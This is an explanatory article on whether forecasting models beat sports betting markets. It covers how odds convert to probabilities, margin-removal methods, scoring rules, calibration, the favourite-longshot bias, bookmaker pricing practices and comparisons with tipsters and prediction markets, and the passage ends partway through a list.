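# Do machine-learning forecasters beat betting markets, and what does that teach AI forecasting?

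## What does it mean to beat a betting market?

In a betting market, people stake money on uncertain events at odds that others offer. Those odds imply a forecast, so the price of a bet on the home side in a football match shows roughly how likely a home win looked to the people who set and took the bets. Sport produces thousands of these forecasts every year, and they can soon be checked against the results. *Integrity at Stake* (2026), a paper on detecting match-fixing, points out that the value of a bet becomes observable at a fixed deadline, usually the final whistle; a share in a company has no such deadline.

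A market price is one kind of human aggregate, a single forecast made from many people's judgements. Statisticians, tipsters and, more recently, builders of machine-learning systems have tried to beat that price. Many have reported that they did, but they often mean different things by it. Simple arithmetic on one invented football match is enough to show the differences.

### From odds to probabilities

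A bookmaker offers odds of 2.00 on the home side, 3.50 on the draw and 4.00 on the away side. These are decimal odds, which state what a winning bet returns per unit staked, including the stake. A ten-euro bet on the home side therefore returns twenty euros if that side wins and nothing otherwise. A bettor who repeatedly takes odds of 2.00 breaks even by winning half the time. The break-even rate is 1/3.50, or 28.6%, at odds of 3.50, and 25% at 4.00. This rate, the reciprocal of the odds, is called the implied probability.

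The three implied probabilities are 0.500, 0.286 and 0.250, and they add up to 1.036. Exactly one of the three results must happen, so true probabilities would add up to 1. The excess of 0.036 is the margin, the bookmaker's charge. A bettor who wants to be certain of collecting €1,000 would have to stake €500 on the home side, €286 on the draw and €250 on the away side, a total of €1,036.

So the bettor loses €36 on stakes of €1,036, which is 3.4% and slightly less than the margin of 3.6%. People often confuse the two figures. Karl Whelan, an economist at University College Dublin, uses "margin" only for the second, and in *How to Calculate the Bookmaker's Profit Margin* he criticizes online calculators that give the first instead. *The Profit-Bias Identity in Sports Betting* (Dmochowski, 2026) distinguishes them for the standard American bet, in which the customer risks $110 to win $100.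 The implied probabilities of the two sides add up to 104.8%, and the bookmaker keeps 4.5% of the money if the bets on the two sides balance. American bettors use "vig" for either number, and sometimes for the 10% surcharge on the stake.

The simplest way to remove the margin is proportional rescaling, which divides the implied probabilities by their sum. In the example this gives 0.483 for the home win, 0.276 for the draw and 0.241 for the away win. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) explains that this method assumes a bettor expects to lose the same share of the stake whichever outcome he backs. If that is true, rescaling recovers exactly the probabilities the bookmaker started from. The assumption often fails because bettors tend to lose more on outsiders than on favourites (the favourite-longshot bias), and rescaling then makes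 outsiders look likelier than they are. Other methods try to correct for this, including one by the economist Hyun Song Shin that treats part of the margin as protection against bettors with inside information.

Real margins are often larger than 3.6%. *Basics of Betting Markets* (Whelan, 2026) gives one bookmaker's odds for Tottenham against Aston Villa in January 2026 as 2.625, 3.40 and 2.50. The implied probabilities add up to 1.075, so a customer could expect to lose about 7% of any stake. To make money, a forecaster has to be better than the price by enough to cover that loss.

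### Why the closing odds are the benchmark

Bookmakers adjust their odds between first posting them and the start of the match, for example when line-ups come out, a goalkeeper fails a fitness test or large bets arrive on one side. The closing odds are the last ones offered before the start, so they have had the most time to reflect this information.

Market prices become slightly more accurate as a game approaches. In *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, Angelini and De Angelis (2026) studied 1,421 basketball games on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if a given team wins. They averaged the squared difference between each contract's price and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. This average squared error was 0.204 a day before the game and 0.199 at the close. Always forecasting a 50% chance would give 0.25.

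Later odds are not always more accurate, though. *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook*, which tracks four bookmakers' odds through 3,681 baseball games, found that for weekend day games, forecasts based on the odds at the start of the game were significantly worse than those from 90 minutes earlier. That is a reason to be cautious about any single closing price, and researchers often average several. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a test of language models on 104 World Cup matches, compares the models with the consensus of 15 to 25 bookmakers, with their margins removed, taken no later than one second before kick-off.

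The closing price is a strict benchmark. A model that forecasts on Thursday competes against a price that reflects Saturday's team news, and Pitcan (2026) acknowledges in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* that this later information alone may explain some of the gap between model and price. Closing odds are also a poor guide to what a bettor could have earned, since he may have bet earlier at a different price. Someone who took odds of 2.10 on the home side in the morning has a better bet than someone who took 2.00 at kick-off, whatever their forecasts.

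### Scoring a forecast

The crudest measure of a forecaster is the share of matches in which the outcome they rated most likely happened. It treats a home win forecast at 0.40 and one forecast at 0.95 as the same prediction. A better measure is a proper score, which gives forecasters the best expected result when they state the true probability. Squared error is proper. If a team has a 0.6 chance of winning, stating 0.6 gives an expected squared error of 0.24, and exaggerating to 0.7 raises it to 0.25. Absolute error is not proper, because in the same example stating 0.6 gives an expected error of 0.48, while claiming certainty gives only 0.40.

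Three proper scores are common in football forecasting, and a lower number is better on all three. Here h, d and a are the probabilities that a forecaster gives to a home win, a draw and an away win. The corresponding H, D and A equal 1 for the actual result and 0 for the other two.

- Brier score = (h − H)² + (d − D)² + (a − A)²
- Log loss = −ln(the probability given to the actual result)
- Ranked probability score = ½ × [(h − H)² + (h + d − H − D)²]

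Suppose the home side wins the example match. The Brier score of the rescaled odds is (0.483 − 1)² + 0.276² + 0.241² = 0.402. Log loss is −ln(0.483) = 0.728. The ranked probability score is ½ × [(0.483 − 1)² + (0.759 − 1)²] = 0.163, where 0.759 is the probability of a home win or a draw. A draw or an away win would have given quite different scores.

| Result | Brier score | Log loss | Ranked probability score |
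|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.402 | 0.728 | 0.163 |
| Draw | 0.816 | 1.288 | 0.146 |
| Away win | 0.885 | 1.421 | 0.404 |

The ranked probability score in the draw row is better than the one for a home win, even though the odds made a draw much less likely. This score treats the results as ordered, with a draw between a home win and an away win, and it penalises probability on an adjacent result less than probability two places away. Both of the other results are adjacent to a draw, so neither gets the larger penalty.

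Researchers dispute whether a score should reward closeness. Constantinou and Fenton (2012) argue that it should, because a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that closeness is irrelevant to the purpose of a score, which is to identify the better forecaster. In one of Wheatcroft's hypothetical matches, the home team wins. Forecast one gave probabilities of 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10 to a home win, a draw and an away win, and forecast two gave 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The ranked probability score, where lower is better, favours forecast one by 0.097 to 0.100. Log loss and the Brier score favour forecast two, which gave the home win a higher probability. In Wheatcroft's simulations, where the true probabilities were known, log loss identified the perfect forecasts faster than the other two scores did.

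All three scores are proper, so a perfect forecaster would rank first under any of them in the long run. But real forecasters are imperfect, and their ranking can change with the score, so a narrow win on only one score deserves some suspicion.

Papers also compute the scores differently. For events with two outcomes, most authors count a single squared error, as Angelini and De Angelis do, so a forecast of one half always scores 0.25. Under the three-way sum above, giving a third to each result scores 0.667. Wheatcroft uses base-2 logarithms, so the 0.728 in the example becomes 1.051. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula, and preferably the same matches.

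### Calibration and discrimination

An average score combines calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 60% of the events it puts at 60% should happen. It discriminates well if it gives clearly different probabilities to events that turn out differently.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of New York, where it rains or snows on about 121 days a year. A forecaster who announces a 33% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The football equivalent is to quote the base rates before every match, which requires no knowledge of who is playing. Over the 7,220 matches of the Italian top division that Pitcan collected, the home side won 44.1%, the away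 side won 29.8% and 26.2% were draws.

A small example shows how the two qualities combine. The home side wins 50 of 100 matches. It is strong in half of them and wins 40 of those 50, and it is weak in the other half and wins 10. Anna always gives the home side a 0.5 chance of winning. Ben gives strong home sides 0.8 and weak ones 0.2. Carla tells strong from weak as well as Ben does but overstates the difference, giving them 0.9 and 0.1. Only Anna and Ben are calibrated. The average squared error is 0.25 for Anna, 0.16 for Ben and 0.17 for Carla.

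Carla's miscalibration costs her 0.01, and her knowledge of the teams gains her 0.09. Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, sets out the general identity behind these sums, which goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

average squared error = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the spread of the outcomes themselves (0.25 here), which no forecaster can change. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in the forecaster's groups lie from the overall average. Goel and colleagues call its square root discrimination, while Foulley uses that word for a closely related quantity. In the example, resolution is 0.3² = 0.09 for Ben and Carla and zero for Anna. Miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01 for Carla and zero for the others.

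Informative forecasts are harder to keep calibrated, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes, because each bolder forecast is another chance to be wrong about a frequency. So calling a forecasting system "well calibrated" is weak praise unless we also know how far its forecasts differ from the base rate.

### Three ways to beat the price

Economists call a market efficient when its prices "fully reflect all available information", the economist Eugene Fama's 1991 wording, which Vaughan Williams takes as standard in *Information Efficiency in Financial and Betting Markets*. Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, stress that an efficient price may still miss the true value, provided that the misses are random and unpredictable. The reason to expect efficiency is bettors' self-interest. As Goel and colleagues put the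 theory, if some poll or model reliably did better than the odds, somebody would bet on the difference until it disappeared.

Because of the margin, a small difference isn't worth betting on, so Whelan uses two definitions of an efficient betting market from a 1988 paper by Richard Thaler and William Ziemba. A market is weakly efficient if every bet loses money on average, and strongly efficient if every bet on an event has the same expected return. Proportional rescaling recovers the right probabilities exactly when the market is strongly efficient.

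Suppose that in the earlier match, with odds of 2.00, 3.50 and 4.00, the true probabilities of a home win, draw and away win are 0.490, 0.272 and 0.238. A forecaster who knows them is more accurate than the market, whose odds imply 0.483, 0.276 and 0.241. The edge, or expected profit per unit staked, is the true probability times the odds, minus one. It is 0.490 × 2.00 − 1 = −2% for a home win and −4.8% for each of the other two outcomes. Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has no profitable bet, so the market is weakly efficient, though not strongly efficient.

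That forecaster has beaten the market in one sense, by scoring better than the price. Over enough such matches, its average log loss would be about 0.0001 lower than the market's, a difference far too small to detect in any ordinary sample.

A forecaster can score worse than the price and still add information to it. Suppose that a home side's chance of winning is 0.5, raised or lowered by 0.2 depending on the strength of the teams and by 0.1 depending on the striker's fitness. The betting public knows how strong the teams are but not whether the striker is fit, so the price implies 0.7 or 0.3. The club physiotherapist knows only about the striker, and forecasts 0.6 or 0.4. The average squared error is 0.21 for the price and 0.24 for the physiotherapist, so the price is more accurate. But anyone who sees both numbers can work out the true chance in every match, which reduces the average error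 to 0.20.

A model can also score nearly as well as the price and add no information to it, most obviously when the odds are one of the model's inputs. Pitcan says that football forecasting studies commonly use the odds this way and then credit the model for coming close to the bookmaker. Researchers test for added information by blending the model's forecast with the price. The pooling weight is the model's share in the blend with the smallest error, and a weight of zero means that the price alone had the smallest error.

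Most bettors take beating the market to mean making money after the margin, and so do Hubáček and Šír. The physiotherapist could easily do this. With a margin of 3.6%, spread proportionally, knowing about the striker as well as the price gives an edge of at least 10% on one side of every match. If the striker mattered by one point instead of ten, the same knowledge would still improve slightly on the price, but even the best available bet would lose about 0.25%.

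A model can also make money without being more accurate than the market. Suppose a model gives the home side of the example match a probability of 0.60 when the true probability is 0.52. The price, at 0.483, is closer to the truth. Backing the home side at 2.00 still has an edge of 4%, because the bet is profitable on average if the true probability is above 0.5. Wunderlich and Memmert (2020), in *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, used simulations and data from three sports to show that positive returns can arise, systematically or by luck, without a more accurate model. They conclude that returns measure profitability and should not be used as a measure of accuracy.

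Luck strongly affects short betting records. If the rescaled odds are exactly right, bets on the home side at 2.00 lose 3.4% on average, but about one bettor in three will still be ahead after a hundred of them. Even over a thousand bets, the standard error of the average return is about 3%, roughly the size of the margin.

A real edge does not guarantee a profit either. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) point out in *KellyBench*, a test in which AI agents bet through a simulated football season, that a model more accurate than the public on average can still ruin its user if it misjudges the edge on some bets. Profit depends as much on the size of the bets as on the forecasts. The best-known rule for sizing bets, Kelly staking, sets each bet at the fraction of the bettor's money that maximises long-run growth, given the odds and the bettor's estimate of the probability of winning. A bettor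 who overestimates that probability therefore bets too much.

### The crowds to compare with

People have measured forecasting systems against several kinds of combined human judgment, including bookmakers' odds. A bookmaker's price reflects both the firm's own estimate and its response to incoming bets. On a betting exchange or prediction market, customers trade with one another, and the price of a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens can be read as the event's probability, give or take fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. In both cases, more confident people can stake more money, which gives their opinions more weight.

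Polls usually give each person one vote. Goel and colleagues paid workers on an online task site three cents per forecast of an American football game, whether or not they were right, and averaged the forecasts of those who called themselves confident. Researchers can also pool the picks that tipsters publish in newspapers or on websites. *Sports forecasting* (Spann and Skiera, 2009) compares tipsters with betting odds and a prediction market for German football. *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds* states the premise of pooling, which is that individual errors cancel out in the average. Superforecasters are people selected for an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Their forecasts are mostly about politics and economics, and a group's forecasts are usually summarized by the median of its members' probabilities.

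A system can score better than any of these crowds and add information to any of their forecasts. But it can make a profit only if someone takes the other side of its bets, and nobody is obliged to accept a bet at a panel's median forecast.

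## How accurate and how efficient are closing odds?

Closing odds are good forecasts, even of situations that bookmakers have rarely met. When European football resumed in empty stadiums during the Covid pandemic, nobody had much data on how far home advantage depends on a crowd. Whelan (2026), in *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, shows that the bookmakers' first prices for these matches implied that home advantage had halved from about a quarter of a goal per match. Once there were enough results to measure the drop, it was almost exactly that size.

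The odds also contain a systematic error, though, and anyone who uses them as a benchmark has to deal with it.

### The favourite-longshot bias

Long shots win less often than their odds imply, and bets on them lose more per dollar than bets on favourites. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, measured this on 84,230 matches in 22 European leagues, using closing odds averaged over many online bookmakers. They removed the bookmakers' margin by proportional rescaling and sorted the 252,690 possible bets into ten equal groups by probability. The average probability was 14% in the lowest group, where a dollar staked returned 83 cents, and 63% in the highest, where it returned 98 cents. These returns imply that bets in the lowest group won about 12% of the time and bets in the highest about 66%.

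Because of the bias, the usual margin calculation also understates the loss from betting the same amount on every outcome of every match. The rescaled odds imply a loss of 6.5%, but the actual loss was 7.8%. The calculation gives most weight to the favourites, on which the bookmaker's margin is smallest.

The usual explanations for the bias are that bettors may enjoy risk or misjudge small probabilities. Moskowitz and Vasudevan (2020), in *What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs?*, connect the bias with a pattern in financial markets, where riskier assets also earn less than they should. In American basketball and football, they found the bias in bets on who wins but not in bets on the winning margin in the same games. They attribute this to a taste for risk, since the two sides of a bet on the winning margin are about equally risky.

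In *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets*, Whelan and Hegarty (2026) instead attribute the bias to disagreement among bettors. Suppose Manchester City have an 80% chance of beating Burnley. An optimistic City fan thinks it is 90% and will accept odds as low as 1.11, which lose 11% on average. An equally optimistic Burnley fan thinks his team's 20% chance is 30% and will accept odds as low as 3.33, which lose 33% on average. A bookmaker without much competition can therefore charge the Burnley fan more.

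Asian handicap bets on the same 84,230 matches support this explanation. In this market, bookmakers deduct goals from the stronger team's score before settling bets. Margins are low, and professional betting syndicates are active. Hegarty and Whelan found no favourite-longshot bias in these bets, even though the average chance of a full payout ranged from 26% in the lowest tenth to 53% in the highest. Bets on long shots lost 3.5% and bets on favourites 4.1%, compared with 9.4% and 6.1% over a similar range of probabilities in ordinary betting on a home win, draw or away win.

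If a taste for risk fully explained the pattern, it should appear in both markets. But the markets differ in their customers as well as their competition, and professionals may care less for long shots. Bookmakers' market power can't fully explain it either, because Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets*, describes the same pattern at racetracks where winners divide the pooled stakes and no bookmaker sets the odds.

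### Better ways to remove the margin

Several methods correct for the bias by taking more of the margin from long shots. The power method raises every implied probability to the same power, chosen so that the results add up to 1. For the example match with odds of 2.00, 3.50 and 4.00, that power is 1.035.

Shin derived his method from a model of inside information. A share z of bettors know the result in advance. The others are each certain of some outcome, and the share who believe in outcome i happens to equal its true probability pᵢ. If outcome i occurs, the bookmaker pays its odds Oᵢ to all the insiders and to those others who picked it. The expected payout per unit staked is the sum over outcomes of

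pᵢ × Oᵢ × [z + (1 − z)pᵢ]

The bookmaker minimises this sum, subject to a limit on the total of the implied probabilities, by setting odds whose implied probabilities are proportional to √(z·pᵢ + (1 − z)·pᵢ²). With z at 2%, the square root is 0.604 for a 60% favourite and 0.059 for a 5% long shot, so the long shot's price rises by 17% and the favourite's by less than 1%. The long shot's price rises more because few ordinary bettors back it, so insiders make up more of the money on it.

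Shin then assumed that the bookmaker makes no profit, which fixes the scale. Turning the relation round gives the formula that forecasters use:

pᵢ = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)qᵢ²/B) − z] / [2(1 − z)]

Here qᵢ is the implied probability 1/Oᵢ, B is the sum of the qᵢ, and z is the value that makes the pᵢ add up to 1. In the example match, z is 0.018.

Goto and colleagues proposed another formula that uses only the odds. It treats each implied probability as an estimate with a standard error of √(1 − qᵢ) and lowers all of them by the same number of standard errors until they add up to 1. They compared the methods on 90,014 football matches from 2012 to 2024, separately for five bookmakers. The table shows what each method gives for the example match and its average log loss on the real matches at two of the bookmakers.

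| Method | Home win | Draw | Away win | Log loss, Interwetten | Log loss, Pinnacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.483 | 0.276 | 0.241 | 1.00575 | 1.00449 |
| Shin | 0.487 | 0.274 | 0.239 | 1.00477 | 1.00432 |
| Power | 0.488 | 0.274 | 0.238 | 1.00455 | 1.00431 |
| Goto and colleagues | 0.490 | 0.273 | 0.237 | 1.00449 | 1.00428 |

Proportional rescaling came last at all five bookmakers. The new method was significantly better than every rival at three of them, but the power method beat it at Bet365 and William Hill, and Shin's method beat it at Bet365. These gaps are tiny beside the 1.099 a forecaster would score by giving each result a one-third probability, but they matter when comparing a model with the market. If a model beats proportionally rescaled Interwetten odds by 0.001, a better formula applied to the same odds would have beaten them by that much too.

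Researchers can also estimate the bias directly from past results. Goto and colleagues raised the implied probabilities to a power, rescaled them, and looked for the power that best fitted the results. A value of 1 would mean no bias. They found 1.06 at Pinnacle and up to 1.15 at Interwetten. At 1.15, if the odds imply that one outcome is four times as likely as another, it is really about five times as likely.

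Draws are an exception. The formulas that correct for the bias predict too few draws, while proportional rescaling gets the number about right. Hegarty and Whelan likewise found that draws paid slightly better than other bets of similar probability. So a single correction for all three results is too crude.

Since 2019, Goto has also used his formula in a yearly contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts forecasting competitions. Entrants submit probabilities for the American college basketball tournaments before they start. He finished in the top 10% in five of nine contests and won one gold medal. An entrant who placed at random would have less than a one in a thousand chance of finishing in the top 10% at least that often. That is a weak comparison, though, and another sensible conversion of the odds might have done as well. The entries also involved other processing, and Goto and colleagues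 don't claim that the formula caused the results.

Shin's formula can be useful even if his story about insiders is wrong. Some researchers have read z literally, as the share of money that insiders bet. Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, calculated an average z of 3.5% for football and 5.9% for tennis, and argues that these values mostly reflect the bookmaker's margin. The correlation between z and the margin was 0.99 in football and 0.97 in tennis. This happens because the model assumes zero profit, which leaves losses to insiders as the only possible reason for a margin. In an even contest between two players, z equals the margin exactly, even if no insiders exist.

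Whelan adds that the estimates imply implausibly high winnings. If the informed bettors knew the result only one time in ten and guessed otherwise, they would still earn about 11% per bet on football. StarLizard, the gambler Tony Bloom's betting firm, aims for 1% to 3%, according to press reports.

### How to test a betting market for efficiency

One test takes the forecast error, which is the result (1 or 0) minus the probability from the price, and checks whether anything known beforehand predicts it. Economists name it after Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz. The regression is

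result − p = a + b·p + c·x + noise

where p is the price's probability and x is some other public information, such as the teams' recent results. In an efficient market a, b and c are all zero. A positive b means that favourites win more often than the price implies and long shots less often. If c differs from zero, the price has neglected x.

Hegarty and Whelan ran an equivalent regression of results on probabilities, in which efficiency requires a slope of 1. They rejected that slope for bets on a home win, draw or away win, but not for Asian handicap bets. The regression tests both the odds and the method of converting them to probabilities, so the rejection may mean that the odds were wrong or that proportional rescaling was the wrong way to remove the margin.

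Whelan compared betting odds with Elo ratings, which rise when a team wins, fall when it loses, and change more after a surprising result. In European football, the two teams' ratings alone explained 9.1% of the variation in results, and the average odds explained 12.1%. Using both explained only 0.03 percentage points more than the odds alone, so the odds already reflected almost all the predictive information in the ratings.

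The other test looks for a betting rule that makes money after the margin. A market can fail the first test and still offer no such rule. Football's favourite-longshot bias is large and well documented, but even the best-paying tenth of bets returned only 98 cents on the dollar. This test can also produce false discoveries, because a researcher who tries enough rules on old results will find some that would have made money.

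### Do bookmakers balance their books?

In a popular account of bookmaking, the bookmaker adjusts the price until each side has attracted the right amount of money, then collects a commission whoever wins. If that were true, the price would depend only on what customers want to bet, which would leave little room for forecasting.

*How Do Markets Function?* (Levitt, 2002) studied betting on American football, where most bets are against a point spread. If the home team is favoured by 3 points, a bet on it wins only if the team wins by more than 3. At the usual stake of $110 to win $100, a bettor must win 52.4% of bets to break even. Levitt obtained the picks from a contest at an online bookmaker during the 2001–02 season, in which 285 people each paid $250 to enter and picked five games a week against the spread. He had 19,770 bets on 242 games and, unlike most earlier researchers, knew how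 many fell on each side.

In the median game, almost two-thirds of the bets were on one side. Favourites attracted 60.6% of the bets, and favourites playing away attracted 68.2%. The size of the spread, the week of the season and the teams explained 48% of the variation in the favourite's share, so a bookmaker who wanted balanced bets could have come much closer to that.

The popular bets also did worse. Bets on visiting favourites won 47.8% of the time, while bets on home underdogs won 57.7%. Because one season is a small sample, Levitt looked at 4,793 games over 21 seasons, in which favourites beat the spread 48.2% of the time. He argues that bookmakers know bettors like favourites and deliberately set the spread slightly too high.

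The gain is easy to calculate. Let f be the share of the money on the favourite, p the probability that the favourite beats the spread, and v the commission of 0.10. For every dollar that bettors try to win, the bookmaker's expected profit is

(2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1

On a $1.10 bet to win $1, the bookmaker's expected gross profit is 5 cents if the money is evenly split or both sides are equally likely to win. It rises to 6.1 cents if 63% of the money is on a side that wins 48% of the time. Levitt estimates from his own data that shading, or moving the spread to exploit bettors' preferences, raised gross profit by 23%. The bookmaker can lose heavily on a single game, but in the 63% example it would lose money over a season less than once in a hundred years.

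Shading has a limit, because anyone can make money by betting against favourites that beat the spread less than 47.6% of the time. Visiting favourites beat it only 46.7% of the time over the 21 seasons, so a bettor who always opposed them would have won 53.3% of his bets and made a small profit. The standard error on those 1,483 games is about 1.3 percentage points, so the record is good evidence that visiting favourites beat the spread less than half the time, but weak evidence that a bettor could have relied on the profit.

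Paul and Weinbach (2007), in *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?*, objected that Levitt's contestants paid nothing extra for each pick and that $250 a season is trivial for many bettors. They collected the share of dollars bet on each team at one online bookmaker for 256 games of the 2006–07 season, and found the same imbalance. Their regression predicts 56% of the money on a home team favoured by 3 points and 72% on a visiting team favoured by 3. When at least 70% of the money was on the favourite, the underdog beat the spread in 66 of 103 games.

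That looks very profitable, but it comes from one season. The same paper notes that backing home underdogs, the rule Levitt's article suggested, lost heavily in the 2005–06 season. Paul and Weinbach think the bias can persist because bookmakers limit or refuse bets and few bettors have enough money to survive a bad year.

Their later work found that bookmakers also take unbalanced bets on college football and professional basketball. The basketball study, *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market* (Paul and Weinbach, 2008), covers four bookmakers over three seasons. In *Bettor Biases and the ‘Home-Underdog’ Bias in the NFL*, Humphreys, Paul and Weinbach attribute the popularity of visiting favourites to a predictable habit of betting on the best teams, which are often favourites even away from home.

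Bookmakers' own records also show that they take risks. Whelan's *The Balanced Book Myth* describes the economist Koleman Strumpf's study of illegal bookmakers prosecuted by the Brooklyn District Attorney between 1995 and 2000. One of them took about half a million dollars in bets a day and often won or lost $100,000. DraftKings, the second-biggest American sports bookmaker, now publishes the share of money bet on each side of its games, and the split is rarely close to even.

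There is solid evidence that bookmakers don't balance their books, but it is less clear how much they shade prices against popular teams. Whelan doubts that DraftKings would publish its figures if they could help customers win. Goto and colleagues based their formula on the assumption that bookmakers want the same profit whatever the result. The evidence of unbalanced books undermines that assumption, but it doesn't affect how well the formula scored.

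### Is the price what the crowd believes?

If bookmakers take sides against their customers, their price can't be the customers' average opinion. In Levitt's contest, typically about two-thirds of the bets on a game were on the same side of the spread. The price reflects the firm's own forecast, what it has learned from incoming bets, and its judgement of how much customers will overpay.

The mixture varies between firms. Hegarty and Whelan distinguish low-margin bookmakers such as Pinnacle, which accept bets from successful professionals and use them to adjust the odds, from retail bookmakers, which restrict such customers and spend on marketing instead. Pinnacle's closing price is closer to an aggregate of human judgments, though it gives most weight to a few well-informed people. Pinnacle also had the smallest favourite-longshot bias of the five bookmakers that Goto and colleagues studied.

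Skewed odds can arise even when bettors are right on average. In Levitt's model, the bookmaker shades the spread only if bettors as a group are biased, but Whelan points out that this depends on both sides of the bet paying the same. When a favourite and a long shot pay different odds, disagreement among bettors is enough for the bookmaker to offer worse value on the long shot.

Levitt also checked whether his contestants had information that the spread did not reflect. They won 50.1% of their bets. Based on how often each type of team beat the spread, the expected rate was 49.45% if a pick's popularity was unrelated to its success. The least popular quarter of picks won only 46.6%, but that quarter covered just 242 games and the effect was not statistically significant. Individuals showed no lasting skill, since a good record up to a given week did not predict success in the next one.

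This matters when researchers report that their model beat "the crowd". A model that outscores a retail bookmaker's rescaled odds may only have corrected for the bookmaker's pricing policy, without adding any information about the teams.

### Calibration across sports

The bias differs considerably between sports. Whelan examined 453,765 bets on European football from 2005 to 2025 and 262,638 on professional tennis from 2010 to 2025. In both sports, rescaled odds gave long shots too high a probability and favourites too low a one, and bettors' loss rate rose ever faster as the chance of winning fell. He also finds the bias in horse racing, golf, ice hockey and American football, but not in American professional basketball or baseball. He suggests that bookmakers offer more competitive odds on those two sports because games almost every night make regular customers valuable. On the prediction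 market Polymarket, *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds the usual pattern when every market counts equally, but the result for long shots depends on the averaging method.

*Predictability in Major League Sports* (2026) covers 81,841 games in the four big American leagues from 2009 to 2025 and scores the rescaled odds on the second half of each season. The probabilities are very close to the observed frequencies in all four leagues. The paper reports no bias for or against long shots, but its figures for returns suggest there is one. It gives returns for ten ranges of probability, and the last two columns below show their averages, weighted by number of games. The Brier scores use one squared error per game.

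| League | Games scored | Brier score of odds | Brier score of home-win rate alone | Return on favourites | Return on underdogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball (MLB) | 19,301 | 0.239 | 0.249 | −5.1% | −6.0% |
| Basketball (NBA) | 9,695 | 0.199 | 0.245 | −3.9% | −7.5% |
| American football (NFL) | 2,124 | 0.203 | 0.249 | −1.1% | −13.6% |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 9,478 | 0.236 | 0.248 | −4.4% | −6.0% |

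Bets on underdogs returned less than bets on favourites in every league. By a rough calculation, the gap in basketball could be luck, which fits Whelan's finding, but the gap in American football is nearly three standard errors. A calibration chart can look good despite a difference in returns this large, because an error of two or three percentage points in a small probability is barely visible but costs a large share of the stake.

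The poor return on American football underdogs is for bets that they will win the game. It doesn't contradict Levitt's finding that underdogs do better than they should, because he studied bets that pay out if the underdog wins the game or loses by less than the spread.

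## Do tipsters, polls and prediction markets forecast better than bookmakers?

In sport, no group of human forecasters has clearly beaten bookmakers' odds. Individual experts do noticeably worse, and sometimes do worse than always picking the home side. Averages of many people's forecasts and prices on prediction markets come very close to matching the odds.

### Experts and tipsters

Boulier and Stekler (2003), in *Predicting the outcomes of National Football League games*, compared the betting market with two sets of forecasts from The New York Times. They covered 1,212 games played between 1994 and 2000 in the National Football League (NFL), the top American football competition. The first set was the sports editor's weekly picks of the winners. The second was the newspaper's power scores, which rated each team on its results, margins of victory and quality of opponents.

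| Forecast | Correct winners |
|---|---|
| Betting favourite | 65.8% |
| Home team | 61.1% |
| Team with the higher power score | 60.8% |
| Sports editor | 59.7% |

The editor knew the power scores and could also consider injuries and weather, but his picks added no significant information once Boulier and Stekler's regression included the power scores and home advantage. He had no special insight into the two New York teams, getting 54.7% of their games right and 60.5% of the others. A statistical model that imitated his past picks did slightly better than he did (61.2% against 60.0%), perhaps because it applied his rules more consistently.

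Some pundits had better records. Cris Collinsworth, a former player, picked the winner in 66% to 69% of games each season from 1996 to 1998, while the betting favourite won 64% to 68% of the games Boulier and Stekler studied in those years. But his record covers whole seasons, and the betting figures leave out the first few weeks. He was also the best of the four former players and coaches Boulier and Stekler listed, and the best of any four will look good partly through luck.

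Song, Boulier and Stekler (2007) used a much larger sample, about 31,000 predictions that experts and statistical systems made before NFL games. The two groups picked winners about equally well, and the betting market beat both. In horse racing, Stekler's *Sports Forecasting* (2007) describes a 1979 study by Stephen Figlewski in which published handicappers picked the winner in 28.7% of races and the betting favourite won 29.4%. Combining the handicappers' picks with the odds did not significantly improve on the odds alone.

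Spann and Skiera compared a prediction market, betting odds and newspaper tipsters over three seasons of German top-division football, from 1999 to 2002. Across 837 matches, the prediction market was right 52.7% of the time and the odds 52.9%. On the 678 matches that tipsters also covered, the prediction market was right 54.3% of the time, the odds 53.7% and the tipsters 42.6%. Always choosing the home side would have been right 50.9% of the time, and choosing at random 38.0%.

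Spann and Skiera calculated that, without a bookmaker's fee, betting on the prediction market's picks would have returned 16.2% over 678 matches, while following the tipsters would have lost 0.2%. But backing every home side would have returned 12.4%, so most of the market's apparent profit came from home teams doing better than their odds implied in those seasons. On the 380 matches where all three forecasts agreed, they were right 57.1% of the time, but following them would have returned only 13.9% without a fee and lost 8.7% with a 25% fee. The forecasts mostly agreed on easier matches, which had shorter odds.

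### "Prediction Without Markets"

In 2010, Goel and colleagues studied how much better markets were than other forecasters, using more than 7,000 NFL games, nearly 20,000 Major League Baseball games and about 100 films. Most early research had asked only whether markets were better.

For American football they compared six methods:

- The Las Vegas betting market, whose point spreads they converted into probabilities with a curve fitted to 7,152 games from 1978 to 2008.
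- TradeSports, an Irish exchange on which people traded contracts on the winner.
- Probability Sports, an online contest with cash prizes. It supplied 1.4 million forecasts of 2,017 games from 2000 to 2007, which they averaged.
- The poll of online workers at three cents a forecast, with 100 people a week during the 2008 season.
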